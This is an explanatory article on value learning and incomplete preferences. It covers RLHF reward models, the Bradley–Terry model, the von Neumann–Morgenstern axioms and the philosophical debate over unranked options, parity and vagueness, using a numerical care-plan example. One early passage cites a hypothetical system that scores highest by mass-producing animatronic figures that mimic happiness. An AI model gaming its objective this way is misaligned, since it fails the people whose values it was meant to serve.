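# Incomplete preferences and incommensurable values in value learning

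## Value learning and complete rankings

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine could infer what people value, so that its designers need not write a goal by hand. A value learner draws on people's choices, their comparisons between outcomes, or their statements about their values. It usually produces a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. Because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, a single utility function ranks every pair of options it covers.

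A person's values may not rank every pair of options. For example, a patient may have to choose between a treatment that offers a longer life in worse health and one that offers a shorter life in better health. The patient may find neither treatment better, yet deny that they are equally good. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. Philosophers often explain the gaps by incommensurable values, meaning values with no common measure. If the gaps are real, a learner that outputs one utility function adds rankings that the person's values do not contain.

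### From comparisons to a reward function

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that goals simple enough to write down tend to leave out something that matters. He discussed an earlier suggestion to build a system that aims at the outward signs of human happiness, as detected by a trained recogniser. Such a system could score highest by producing great numbers of cheap animatronic figures that mimic those signs. As an alternative, Soares considered a system that learns from labelled examples. It predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and takes the action that leads to the best one. Each new labelled example adjusts the ratings. This procedure presupposes that some outcome is rated at least as high as every other.

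*What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, describes the most demanding version of value learning. The aim is to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. A system that maximised this function could do better for people than they could do for themselves.

Methods used in practice have narrower aims but the same form of output. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for each step of behaviour, from what a person does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers one from a person's judgements of a system's behaviour. Direct preference optimization uses such judgements to train the system without a separate reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a wider critique of preference-based alignment, observes that all three assume a reward or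 utility function models human preferences well. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related complaint that simple utility functions have obscured how some human values follow from others.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out what became the standard method for learning from pairwise comparisons, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. Training adjusts a neural network, the reward model, so that the clips people prefer receive a higher total reward. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise this predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with human feedback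 needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The method uses several hundred to several thousand comparisons to learn a function that assigns a number to any clip the agent might produce, including clips that nobody has seen.

The contractors could give four answers: the first clip is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or "I cannot compare them". The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and excluded pairs that a contractor could not compare.

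### Preference, indifference and completeness

Decision theory can define all four answers with one relation. Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y".

- x is better than y, written x ≻ y, if x ≿ y but not y ≿ x. The matching attitude is preference.
- x and y are equally good, written x ~ y, if x ≿ y and y ≿ x. The matching attitude is indifference.
- x and y are unranked if neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x.

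A ranking is transitive if x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z. It is complete if, for every x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x, or both. A complete ranking leaves no pair unranked, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked is a partial ranking, which mathematicians call a preorder.

A ranking can have gaps without being inconsistent. Someone who prefers x to both y and z, but has no ranking of y against z, violates only completeness. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has circular preferences, which violate transitivity.

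### Two care plans

A small numerical case makes the difference between a gap and a tie easier to see. An elderly woman needs support, and her family is comparing care plans. Each plan has a score from 0 to 10 for the independence it leaves her and another for her safety. Plan A keeps her in her own home with visiting helpers and scores (8, 3). Plan B moves her to a residential home and scores (3, 8). The figures are illustrative. The value of a plan is

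value = w × independence + (1 − w) × safety,

where w is the weight on independence. Suppose that her values exclude any weight below 0.4 or above 0.6, and that every weight in between is acceptable.

| Weight on independence | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0 |

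The value of A minus the value of B is 10w − 5, so plan B has the higher value when the weight w is below 0.5, and plan A does when it is above 0.5. A learner that must output a single utility function of this form has to choose one weight, and so has to conclude that A is better, that B is better, or that they tie. The woman's values, as the example describes them, don't favour one acceptable weight over another.

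### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The usual theoretical justification for a single utility function is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem has four axioms about preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The notation pL + (1 − p)N means a gamble that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise.

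- Completeness: for all lotteries L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. A component that two gambles share makes no difference to their ranking.
- Continuity: if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ M for a series of probabilities p that approach a limit, the same holds at the limit, and likewise when M is the better side. Textbooks give several versions of this axiom, which are equivalent in the presence of the other three.

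A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function u exists such that

L ≿ M if and only if E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)],

where E[u(L)] is the expected utility of L, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: adding a constant to u, or multiplying u by a positive number, leaves every ranking as it was.

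The "if and only if" requires completeness. The right-hand side compares two real numbers, one of which is always at least as large as the other. If L and M were unranked, the left-hand side would be false in both directions but the right-hand side would be true in at least one, so no single function can represent an unranked pair in this way.

The proof uses the completeness axiom to find the utility of plan A. It compares A with a gamble that yields a perfect plan (10, 10) with probability p and the worst possible plan (0, 0) otherwise. At p = 0 the gamble is worse than A, and at p = 1 it is better. By completeness, at every probability in between, either the gamble is at least as good as A or A is at least as good as the gamble. By continuity, the range of probabilities for which each of these holds includes its endpoints. The two ranges together cover every probability from 0 to 1, so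 they must share one at which the gamble and A are equally good. That probability serves as the utility of A.

Suppose the woman ranks one option at least as high as another only when every acceptable weight gives it at least as high a value. The gamble has an expected value of 10p at every weight, whereas A's value ranges from 5.0 to 6.0. Plan A is better than the gamble for every p up to 0.5, and the gamble is better from 0.6 upwards. Between those probabilities, she ranks neither option at least as high as the other. At p = 0.55, for example, the gamble has a value of 5.5, which is more than A's value at a weight of 0.4 and less than A's value at a weight of 0.6. No probability makes the two equally good, so the proof cannot assign a number to A. These preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, and fail only completeness. Much of the theory still holds without completeness.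 In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represent such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one.

The theorem is therefore only a conditional foundation for value learning, because it guarantees a single utility function for a person whose preferences are complete but provides no evidence that anyone's preferences are complete.

### The Bradley–Terry model

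Real answers vary from one occasion to the next and contain mistakes, so a learner also needs an account of how preferences produce answers. Most reward learning uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person chooses x over y is the logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues defined u as the total predicted reward of a clip and compared the scale to Elo chess ratings, in which the gap in points predicts how often one player beats another. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The same formula follows from the Boltzmann model of choice, common in alignment research, in which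 the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its expected utility.

Training searches for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. For a single pair in isolation, if people choose x over y in a share f of the comparisons, the best-fitting difference u(x) − u(y) is ln(f / (1 − f)). A share of 60% gives a difference of about 0.41, and a share of 50% gives 0.

The model cannot represent the answer "unranked". The probabilities of choosing x and choosing y always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a third answer, and a difference of 0 already means "equally good". The care plans show how easily an unranked pair can be mistaken for an equally good one. If the values in the table are taken as utilities, a person who answers with a weight of 0.4 chooses A over B 27% of the time, and one who answers with a weight of 0.6 does so 73% of the time. If half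 the answers come from each weight, A wins exactly 50% of the comparisons, and the learner infers a tie that neither weight supports.

Discarding the pairs that people decline to compare does not help either, because the output still assigns a number to each plan. Comparisons of A and B with other plans determine their numbers, which then rank A against B.

Work from 2026 largely keeps to this design. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each user a separate reward model, which respects differences between people, but each model learns from binary labels. The labels in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) include a third value for equal preference. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses an AI model that reads images and text as the labeller, mentions a "no discernible preference" option that covers both ties and incomparable options. *On Generalizing Preference-based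 Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It identifies completeness as a standing assumption of the field and treats "incomparable" as a separate answer.

### Early doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about the completeness axiom, as Drago and colleagues point out. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* they considered a person who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call the two equally desirable, and granted that allowing for such cases "may even in a way be more realistic". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without the axiom. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. All of them describe real people inaccurately, but completeness was the only one he also found hard to accept as a standard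 for how people ought to choose.

In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant defends the single utility function while granting that people contradict themselves and that their behaviour may therefore fit no utility function. The participant argues that one could still, in theory, rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best one, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. This assumes only that the sequences can be ordered, which the participant thinks is very reasonable. Another participant objects that much of this ranking would consist of difficult judgement calls. The reply is that, in principle, there is some best way to make them.

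That reply assumes what Aumann doubted. Further reflection might narrow the acceptable weights to a single one, which would mean the two care plans had a ranking all along that the family had not yet found. But reflection might also leave every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable. In that case, if A and B are the only plans available, neither is best, and a utility function that favours one gets that ranking from its designer or from accidents in the data. This leaves open whether a value learner must output one complete ranking or whether the right output may leave some options unranked.

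## The argument that some options are unranked

A ranking does not need a common measure, so incommensurable values do not by themselves show that some options are unranked. Even if independence and safety have no common measure, a care plan that offers more independence could still rank above or below one that offers more safety. Philosophers who believe in unranked options mostly rely on a different argument, based on whether a slight improvement to one of two options makes it the better one.

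### Incommensurable values and unranked options

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang argues that incommensurable items can still be ranked. No common unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, yet the achievement clearly contributes more. We can rank two options if we know which is better, even if we don't know by how much.

The same holds in the care example, where the range of acceptable weights leaves no exact rate of exchange between independence and safety. Suppose the family also considers a badly run residential home that scores (3, 4), one point safer than plan A's (8, 3). A is worth 5.0 against the home's 3.6 at a weight of 0.4 on independence, and 6.0 against 3.4 at a weight of 0.6, so A ranks above the home at every acceptable weight.

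The converse inference is valid. If two options are unranked, the values at stake have no common measure of overall value, because such a measure would rank any two options it covered.

Some writers use "incommensurable" for the unranked options themselves, which makes it easy to confuse a missing ranking with a difference in kind. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the word this way but adds that the relation holds between options, not between objectives. A consumer who compares three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges may be indifferent, or may have no ranking. Apples and oranges differ in kind in both cases, so that difference cannot show whether the consumer is indifferent or has no ranking.

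An online essay, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies Chang's distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It treats helpfulness and harmfulness as incommensurable, but still holds that, with respect to benefiting humanity, refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better than explaining it. The essay concludes that developers should ask people to compare whole responses instead of scoring each value separately and combining the scores. This removes the need for a common unit, but the essay also assumes that people can rank every pair of whole responses, which the method does not guarantee.

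### The small-improvement argument

The earliest version of the argument that Chang knows of is by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published it in 1974. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave an influential version about the value of options in the 1980s. Chang's own version runs as follows:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
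3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore, A is not better than B, worse than B or equally as good as B.

Step 4 relies on the principle that equally good options are interchangeable in comparisons. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts premise 3.

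Chang requires every comparison in the argument to concern the same respect. Otherwise, someone could "improve" A by adding something irrelevant to the original comparison, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, and the later comparisons would concern a different respect.

Raz compared a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer. In Chang's adaptation, someone judges that neither career is better, and still thinks so after the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra ten dollars would have made the clarinettist's career better.

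The care plans behave the same way. Plan A+ scores (9, 3), one point more for independence than A, so it is better than A at every acceptable weight. Plan B scores (3, 8). At a weight of 0.4, A+ totals 5.4 and B totals 6.0, while at a weight of 0.6, A+ totals 6.6 and B totals 5.0. All three premises are therefore true. For A to beat B at every acceptable weight through independence alone, it would need to gain more than 2.5 points. This is impossible because its independence score would have to exceed 10.5 on a scale that ends at 10. If 0.5 were the only acceptable weight, A and B would tie at 5.5, and any gain would put A ahead.

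The care example satisfies the premises by construction. It proves that they are consistent with each other and with a transitive ranking, but not that anyone's values fit them. Chang cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people do make such judgements.

In a well-known case described by Jean-Paul Sartre, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his elderly mother. Wang applies the small-improvement test to this case. The student finds neither option better. Suppose he then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If he still finds neither option better, he did not regard them as equally good. Wang thinks the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, because he would still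 have to decide how much weight each consideration deserves.

The argument depends on transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* shows that someone who assumes completeness can use the same premises to argue against transitivity. Given completeness, A and B are equally good because neither is better, and B is at least as good as A+ because A+ is not better than B. Since A+ is better than A, transitivity would make B better than A, which contradicts the premise that neither is better. The small-improvement argument therefore supports unranked options only for someone with an independent reason to keep transitivity. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) accept transitivity and defend completeness, so they have to reject one of the premises.

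### Ignorance of a hidden ranking

Epistemicists hold that options which seem unranked do have a ranking, and that people do not know what it is. Regan (1997) argues from the requirements of practical reason that all options are comparable in G. E. Moore's sense of "good". Forrester argues in *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (2022) that of any two good things, either one is better or they are equally good.

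On this view, one weight in the care example is correct, although the family cannot tell which. Four possible weights give these results:

| Correct weight | Ranking, best first | "Neither A nor B is better" | "A+ is not better than B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | B, A+, A | False | True |
| 0.48 | A+, B, A | False | False |
| 0.50 | A+, then A and B tied | True | False |
| 0.55 | A+, A, B | False | False |

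At least one premise of the small-improvement argument is false whatever the correct weight is, but each can look plausible because nobody knows the weight.

Forrester argues that epistemicism leaves less of the structure of value unexplained. In the care example, let A's safety score vary while its independence stays at 8. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, B is better while A's safety is below 0.5, and A is better once its safety is above about 4.7. Anyone who believes the plans are unranked between those scores has to explain why the gap begins and ends there. If only one weight is correct, there is only one turning point to explain. For a weight of 0.5, it is a safety score of 3. But epistemicists also have to explain what makes one exact weight correct, and nothing in the woman's values, as the example describes them, determines an exact weight.

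Chang's main reply concerns matters on which a person has special authority. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream to the pie makes it taste better than before, but still neither better nor worse than the sorbet. Your own judgement largely settles how the desserts taste to you now, which is all that is being compared, so there seems to be no hidden fact for you to miss. Chang makes the same point about a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

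She allows for a margin of error in such judgements, and suggests a larger improvement, two dollops of cream and some cinnamon, if the first is too slight to notice. The new pie then certainly tastes better than the old one. But the comparison between pie and sorbet may have a wider margin of error because the two taste so different. An epistemicist can therefore grant that people know their own tastes well and still deny that they know them this precisely.

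For choices without such authority, Chang argues that knowledge is too high a standard. A person on the way to work may not know that the kitchen lights are off, but still be certain enough that going back to check would be irrational. Similarly, people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good, although higher stakes require more confidence. This reply helps only if the confidence is justified, and epistemicists think it is not.

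If epistemicism is true, a person who declines to rank A and B is ignorant of her own values or of how the options compare. A complete ranking is still the right target for a value learner, and her refusal is a reason to seek more evidence about the correct weight. *Parity versus Ignorance*, which defends epistemicism, describes this ignorance as irresolvable, so the learner may never find that evidence. It might then have to consider the same range of weights as before, but as rival guesses at one correct weight rather than as equally acceptable.

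### Being unsure and judging "not better"

Sartre's student could be unable to say that joining the Free French is better simply because he has not reached a verdict. His case supports the premises of the small-improvement argument only if he judges that joining is not better.

Gustafsson and Espinoza raised a related objection to the version of the argument that concerns preferences. They claimed that that version's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise avoids the conflict.

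Dorr and colleagues suspect that people sometimes say "not" when they mean "not definitely". For example, people sometimes say that a man with thinning hair is not bald, but not *not* bald either, which is a contradiction if taken literally but makes sense on this reading. Likewise, someone who says that neither of two comedians is funnier, and that they are not equally funny, may mean only that no ranking definitely holds, which is compatible with a complete ranking. Dorr and colleagues also observe that defenders of unranked options tend to hedge, writing that one "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither option is better. Gustafsson (2013) similarly objects that some of the comparisons in the argument may be indeterminate.

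Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, the logic of small improvements commits the chair to the view that one extra class taught by either candidate would have made that candidate's CV the better one. Dorr and colleagues find this pedantic. They suggest that people first apply a coarse standard, on which the CVs count as equal, and switch to a finer one when someone mentions a small difference. On this account, no single standard makes all the premises true.

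The shift in standards explains well why ten dollars does not decide between two careers, but it works less well for larger improvements. A gain of two points out of ten would matter even on a fairly coarse standard, yet it leaves plan A unranked against B. Whether people's real preferences would still leave options unranked after an improvement of that size is an empirical question.

These objections affect how a value learner should record a refusal to compare. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors could answer "I cannot compare them". A person might give that answer after concluding that neither clip is better, or because they have reached no conclusion. If the second reading is possible, the learner cannot count the refusal as evidence of a gap in the person's values or of a tie. It would have to ask whether the person had reached a conclusion.

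### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues also argue directly for completeness, from the way comparative words work. They defend Comparability, the principle that if two things can each be assessed for some quality, at least one of them has that quality at least as much as the other. The principle covers "healthy", "funny" and "beautiful" as well as "good". It does not imply that the square root of two and the Eiffel Tower can be compared in height, because a number has no height to assess.

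Dorr and colleagues base their case on inferences that speakers treat as valid. For example, people infer from "plan A isn't as good as plan B" that plan B is better. If the plans were unranked, the first statement would be true and the second false. An opponent could answer that speakers who use comparative words already assume that the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditional sentences, which normally preserve such assumptions. Someone can say "even if plan A is as good as plan B, we can't afford it" without assuming that the plans are comparable, so comparative words do not seem to require that assumption.

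Another inference, called Strong Monotonicity, creates a more serious difficulty. If x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist is barely good, that the same career with ten dollars less in salary is not good, and that a legal career is supposedly unranked against both.

- If the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career.
- If the legal career is not good, the higher-paid musical career is better than it.

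Either way, the legal career ranks above or below one of the musical careers. Defenders of unranked options could accept that no career is unranked against both a good career and one that is not good. Dorr and colleagues call this ad hoc, because the same trade-offs between music and law exist on both sides of the line between good and not good. They add that "very good" and "extremely good" would require further lines of the same kind.

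The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity, and the care example shows how it could fail. Suppose a plan counts as good if it is worth at least 5 at every acceptable weight. Plan A is good, because its value runs from 5.0 to 6.0. A plan that scores (10, 1) is not good, because it is worth only 4.6 at a weight of 0.4. But at a weight of 0.6 it is worth 6.4, which is more than A, so A is not better at every acceptable weight. Dorr and colleagues would object that a good plan is obviously better than one that is not good. The dispute is then about whether that judgement is more reliable than the judgement that some options are unranked. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of unranked options. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive controversial conclusions from Comparability in a companion paper,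 and acknowledge there that opponents may treat those conclusions as further reasons to reject Comparability.

If Comparability is true, a value learner can infer "B is better" from "A isn't as good as B". If it is false, that inference adds a ranking the person never expressed. Comparability also implies that when a person declines to rank A and B, either A is better, B is better, or they are equally good. The learner cannot work out which from Comparability alone, and Dorr and colleagues allow that "better" may be too vague for any of the three answers to be definitely true.

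## What it is for options to be unranked

When we call plans A and B unranked, we state only which relations do not hold between them. Philosophers who believe such cases exist disagree about what underlies them. Some hold that the plans cannot be compared at all, others that they stand in a fourth relation, others that it is indeterminate which plan is better, and others that it is permissible to prefer either.

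### Incomparability

Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of the view that unranked options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) explains incomparability by distinguishing positive from negative relations. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, while "not worse than" is a negative relation. Two options are incomparable if only negative relations hold between them.

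The case for incomparability starts from the conclusion of the small-improvement argument and adds an assumption that Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis: if two things are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. Together these imply that some options are incomparable.

Chang questions whether the Trichotomy Thesis is true by definition. She asks the reader to imagine a philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse", and so classes equally good things as incomparable. That philosopher seems to have overlooked a relation, which suggests that comparability means more than a fixed list of relations. The list of "better", "worse" and "equally good" might therefore be incomplete too.

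In *Hard Choices*, Chang also objects that incomparability cannot explain how people choose rationally in hard cases. Someone deliberating over two careers sometimes concludes, apparently rationally, that she has most reason to take one of them. If the careers are incomparable, it is unclear what could support that conclusion. Raz answers that when someone chooses between a pear and a banana, wanting the pear can make choosing it rational, even though the want is not one of the reasons being compared. Chang replies that if the want was relevant from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it was not, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one, in which the pear is better.

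The objection depends on the premise that a rational choice needs a positive comparison between the options. An incomparabilist can deny this and hold that it is enough for the chosen option not to be worse. Chang thinks that "not worse" supports a choice only if it describes how the options compare, and that it can't do this when they are incomparable.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang herself thinks many supposedly incomparable options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity. In *Hard Choices* she describes it through the difference in value between two options. If one option is better, the difference favours it. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference favours neither but is larger than zero. For example, a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie can differ a great deal in how they please without either being tastier.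 Incomparable options have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero.

Her main argument that some unranked options are comparable is the chaining argument:

1. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative.
2. Imagine a sculptor who is slightly worse than Michelangelo in one respect of creativity and otherwise the same. Repeat this until the sequence reaches Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor.
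3. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. Going back up the sequence, Mozart is therefore comparable with each sculptor, including Michelangelo.
6. None of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so a fourth one does.

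The care plans give a numerical example of a chain. A plan that scores (8, 0) is worse than plan B, at (3, 8), for every acceptable weight. If its safety score rises by 0.1 at a time, it becomes plan A, at (8, 3), after thirty steps. B stops being better at the sixth step, when safety goes from 0.5 to 0.6. On the incomparability account, that tenth of a point makes the plans impossible to compare, whereas on Chang's account it moves them from one kind of comparison to another, which she finds much easier to believe.

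Chang limits the principle in step 4 to comparisons that balance one respect against another. Some comparisons follow a rule instead. For example, economists who thought that different people's well-being could not be compared used the Pareto rule, under which one state of affairs is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose two people's well-being is (10, 9) in one state and (9, 10) in another. Neither state is better under this rule, but raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes that state better. A small change in one respect therefore makes two incomparable states comparable.

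The ranking in the care example also follows a rule, since one plan ranks above another only if no acceptable weight puts the second plan ahead. This is the Pareto rule with weights in place of people. An incomparabilist could therefore conclude that the chaining argument does not apply. Chang could answer that each weight is a way of balancing independence against safety, so the two can be traded off even if no single rate of exchange is correct. The numbers in the example are consistent with both views.

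A chain can also fail if its small steps add up to a new kind of value. In Chang's example, a lawyer's salary rises gradually from $82,000 to $515,600 and at some point puts the lawyer in the upper class, so the careers then differ in more than salary. She replies that not every chain has this problem and that her argument needs only one that does not.

The most serious objection is that the argument is a sorites. In the classic sorites, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, so a single grain would have to be a heap. The error comes from the vagueness of "heap". If "comparable" is vague too, each step in Chang's chain can seem correct even though the chain starts with comparable things and ends with incomparable ones. Chang points out that arguments of this form can be sound. For example, zero is a natural number and adding one to a natural number gives another,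 so every number reached this way is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" is not vague because, unlike "bald", it does not come in degrees, but she does not consider this decisive.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the argument faces a dilemma. "Comparable" must be either vague or precise. If it is vague, step 4 is suspect for the same reason as the premise about heaps. If it is precise, an incomparabilist can accept that comparability ends at an exact point in the chain, and step 4 merely assumes that there is no such point. The principle may still be more plausible than its denial, but the argument then rests on an intuition that the incomparabilist need not share.

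Parity also lacks an agreed formal definition. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents each item as a vector, a list with one number for each respect of a value. In this model, two items are on a par when each is better than the other in some respect. This condition alone is too broad. The badly run residential home meets it because it is slightly safer than plan A, yet A is better at every acceptable weight. A vector model of parity therefore also needs limits on how the respects trade off.

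### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022) that supposedly unranked options are borderline cases of "better", a view he first defended in the 1990s. He uses supervaluation, a theory on which a vague word has many admissible precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise.

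In the care example, each acceptable weight can serve as a sharpening of "better". "A is better than B" is true at weights above 0.5 and false at the others, so it is indeterminate. "Neither plan is better" is true only at 0.5, so it is also indeterminate. But "one plan is better or they are equally good" is true at every weight, so it is definitely true. Broome can therefore keep the principle of Comparability, which Dorr and colleagues defend, without supposing that one weight is correct but unknown. He can also explain the appeal of the small-improvement argument much as epistemicists do, by saying that each premise is true on some sharpening but no sharpening makes them all true.

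Broome calls this soft incommensurateness. Hard incommensurateness would mean it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Both incomparability and parity require the hard kind.

Broome's original argument against hard incommensurateness relied on what he calls the collapsing principle. It says that if it is definite that X is not better than Y, but not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The reasoning is that Y already has a higher standing than X in the comparison, which is enough to make it better.

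The collapsing principle conflicts with a real gap that has blurred edges. Suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.55 is definitely acceptable, but it is vague whether the acceptable range ends at 0.55 or extends to 0.6. Compare B with a plan that scores (8, 1). If the range ends at 0.55, B is better at every acceptable weight. If it extends to 0.6, the plans are unranked, because at 0.6 the other plan is worth 5.2 and B only 5.0. So the other plan is definitely not better than B, and it is indeterminate whether B is better. The principle then implies that B is definitely better, which contradicts this indeterminacy. Anyone who believes in a real gap must therefore either give it sharp edges or reject the principle.

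Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, gives a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He prefers to take his holidays in large countries and otherwise does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about China and France makes France definitely not large, so the principle produces a contradiction from an ordinary borderline case.

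Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also found the principle dubious. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle has the consequence Elson describes, but still considers it implausible. Broome accepts Elson's counterexample. He notes that the counterexample depends on an unusual preference, which ranks all large countries equally with one another and all other countries equally with one another, and he thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

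Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker principle, which concludes only that Y is definitely either better than X or equally good. The two versions differ in the care example when a plan scores (8, 0.5). At a weight of 0.6 this plan and B are both worth 5.0, and at every other acceptable weight B is worth more. The original principle wrongly implies that B is definitely better, while the weaker one correctly implies only that B is definitely either better or equally good. The weaker version would still rule out hard incommensurateness, but Broome sees no reason to believe it once the original has failed.

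Broome now relies more on two other considerations. One is that being unranked seems to come in degrees. A plan that scores (8, 4) beats B at every weight above 0.44, and one that scores (8, 1) does so only above 0.58. Both are borderline cases of "better than B", but the first comes closer to being better. Hard incommensurateness alone doesn't allow for such degrees, since it would be definitely false that either plan is better than B. He admits that a more elaborate theory could allow for them.

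The other consideration is a puzzle about successive choices, which Broome presents with Sartre's student. In the care example, suppose the woman chooses B over A+. The next day, when A+ is no longer available, she gives up B for A. She ends up with A, although she could have had the better plan, A+. If the unranked pairs are cases of hard incommensurateness, neither plan she chose was worse than its alternative. If they are cases of vagueness, one of her choices was definitely a mistake, because B was better than A at any weight below 0.5, and A+ was better than B at any weight of 0.5 or more. It is indeterminate which choice was the mistake. Broome considers this the right verdict, but someone who thinks she merely changed her mind and did nothing wrong will count it against his account.

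Chang objects to the vagueness account on the grounds that people settle hard cases differently from borderline cases of a vague word. Suppose Jack has to sort people as "bald" or "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack may put Herbert in either group, and if Jill puts him in the other, they do not really disagree. But if Jack judges Mozart more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Chang says that hard cases have a "resolutional remainder", meaning that even with a list of the admissible ways to resolve the case, people still face the question of which one to adopt. The same applies to the weights, because how much independence matters is itself a substantive question. Chang later added that a remainder does not imply that one option must turn out to be better, since the open question is which relation holds, and the answer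 could be parity.

Defenders of vagueness could reply that people argue about which option is "better" even in borderline cases because the answer bears on what they should do. Chang answers that existing theories of vagueness allow borderline cases to be resolved arbitrarily, so her opponents need a new theory for evaluative words, though she grants that there may be one. The vagueness account does not depend on the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, instead defends it by arguing that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of unranked options.

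### Permissible preferences

In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) analyses value in terms of the preferences that it is rational to have. He builds on Joshua Gert's distinction between preferences that rationality requires and those that it merely permits. On his analysis, one option is better than another if and only if rationality requires anyone familiar with both to prefer it. The options are on a par if rationality permits preferring either one.

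Rabinowicz models this with the set of all rationally permissible preference rankings. Some of these rankings may themselves have gaps, because a person can lack a preference without being indifferent. Such a person sees reasons on both sides and, if forced to choose, does so without resolving the conflict. The value relations are then as follows:

- x is better than y if every permissible ranking places x above y.
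- x and y are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level.
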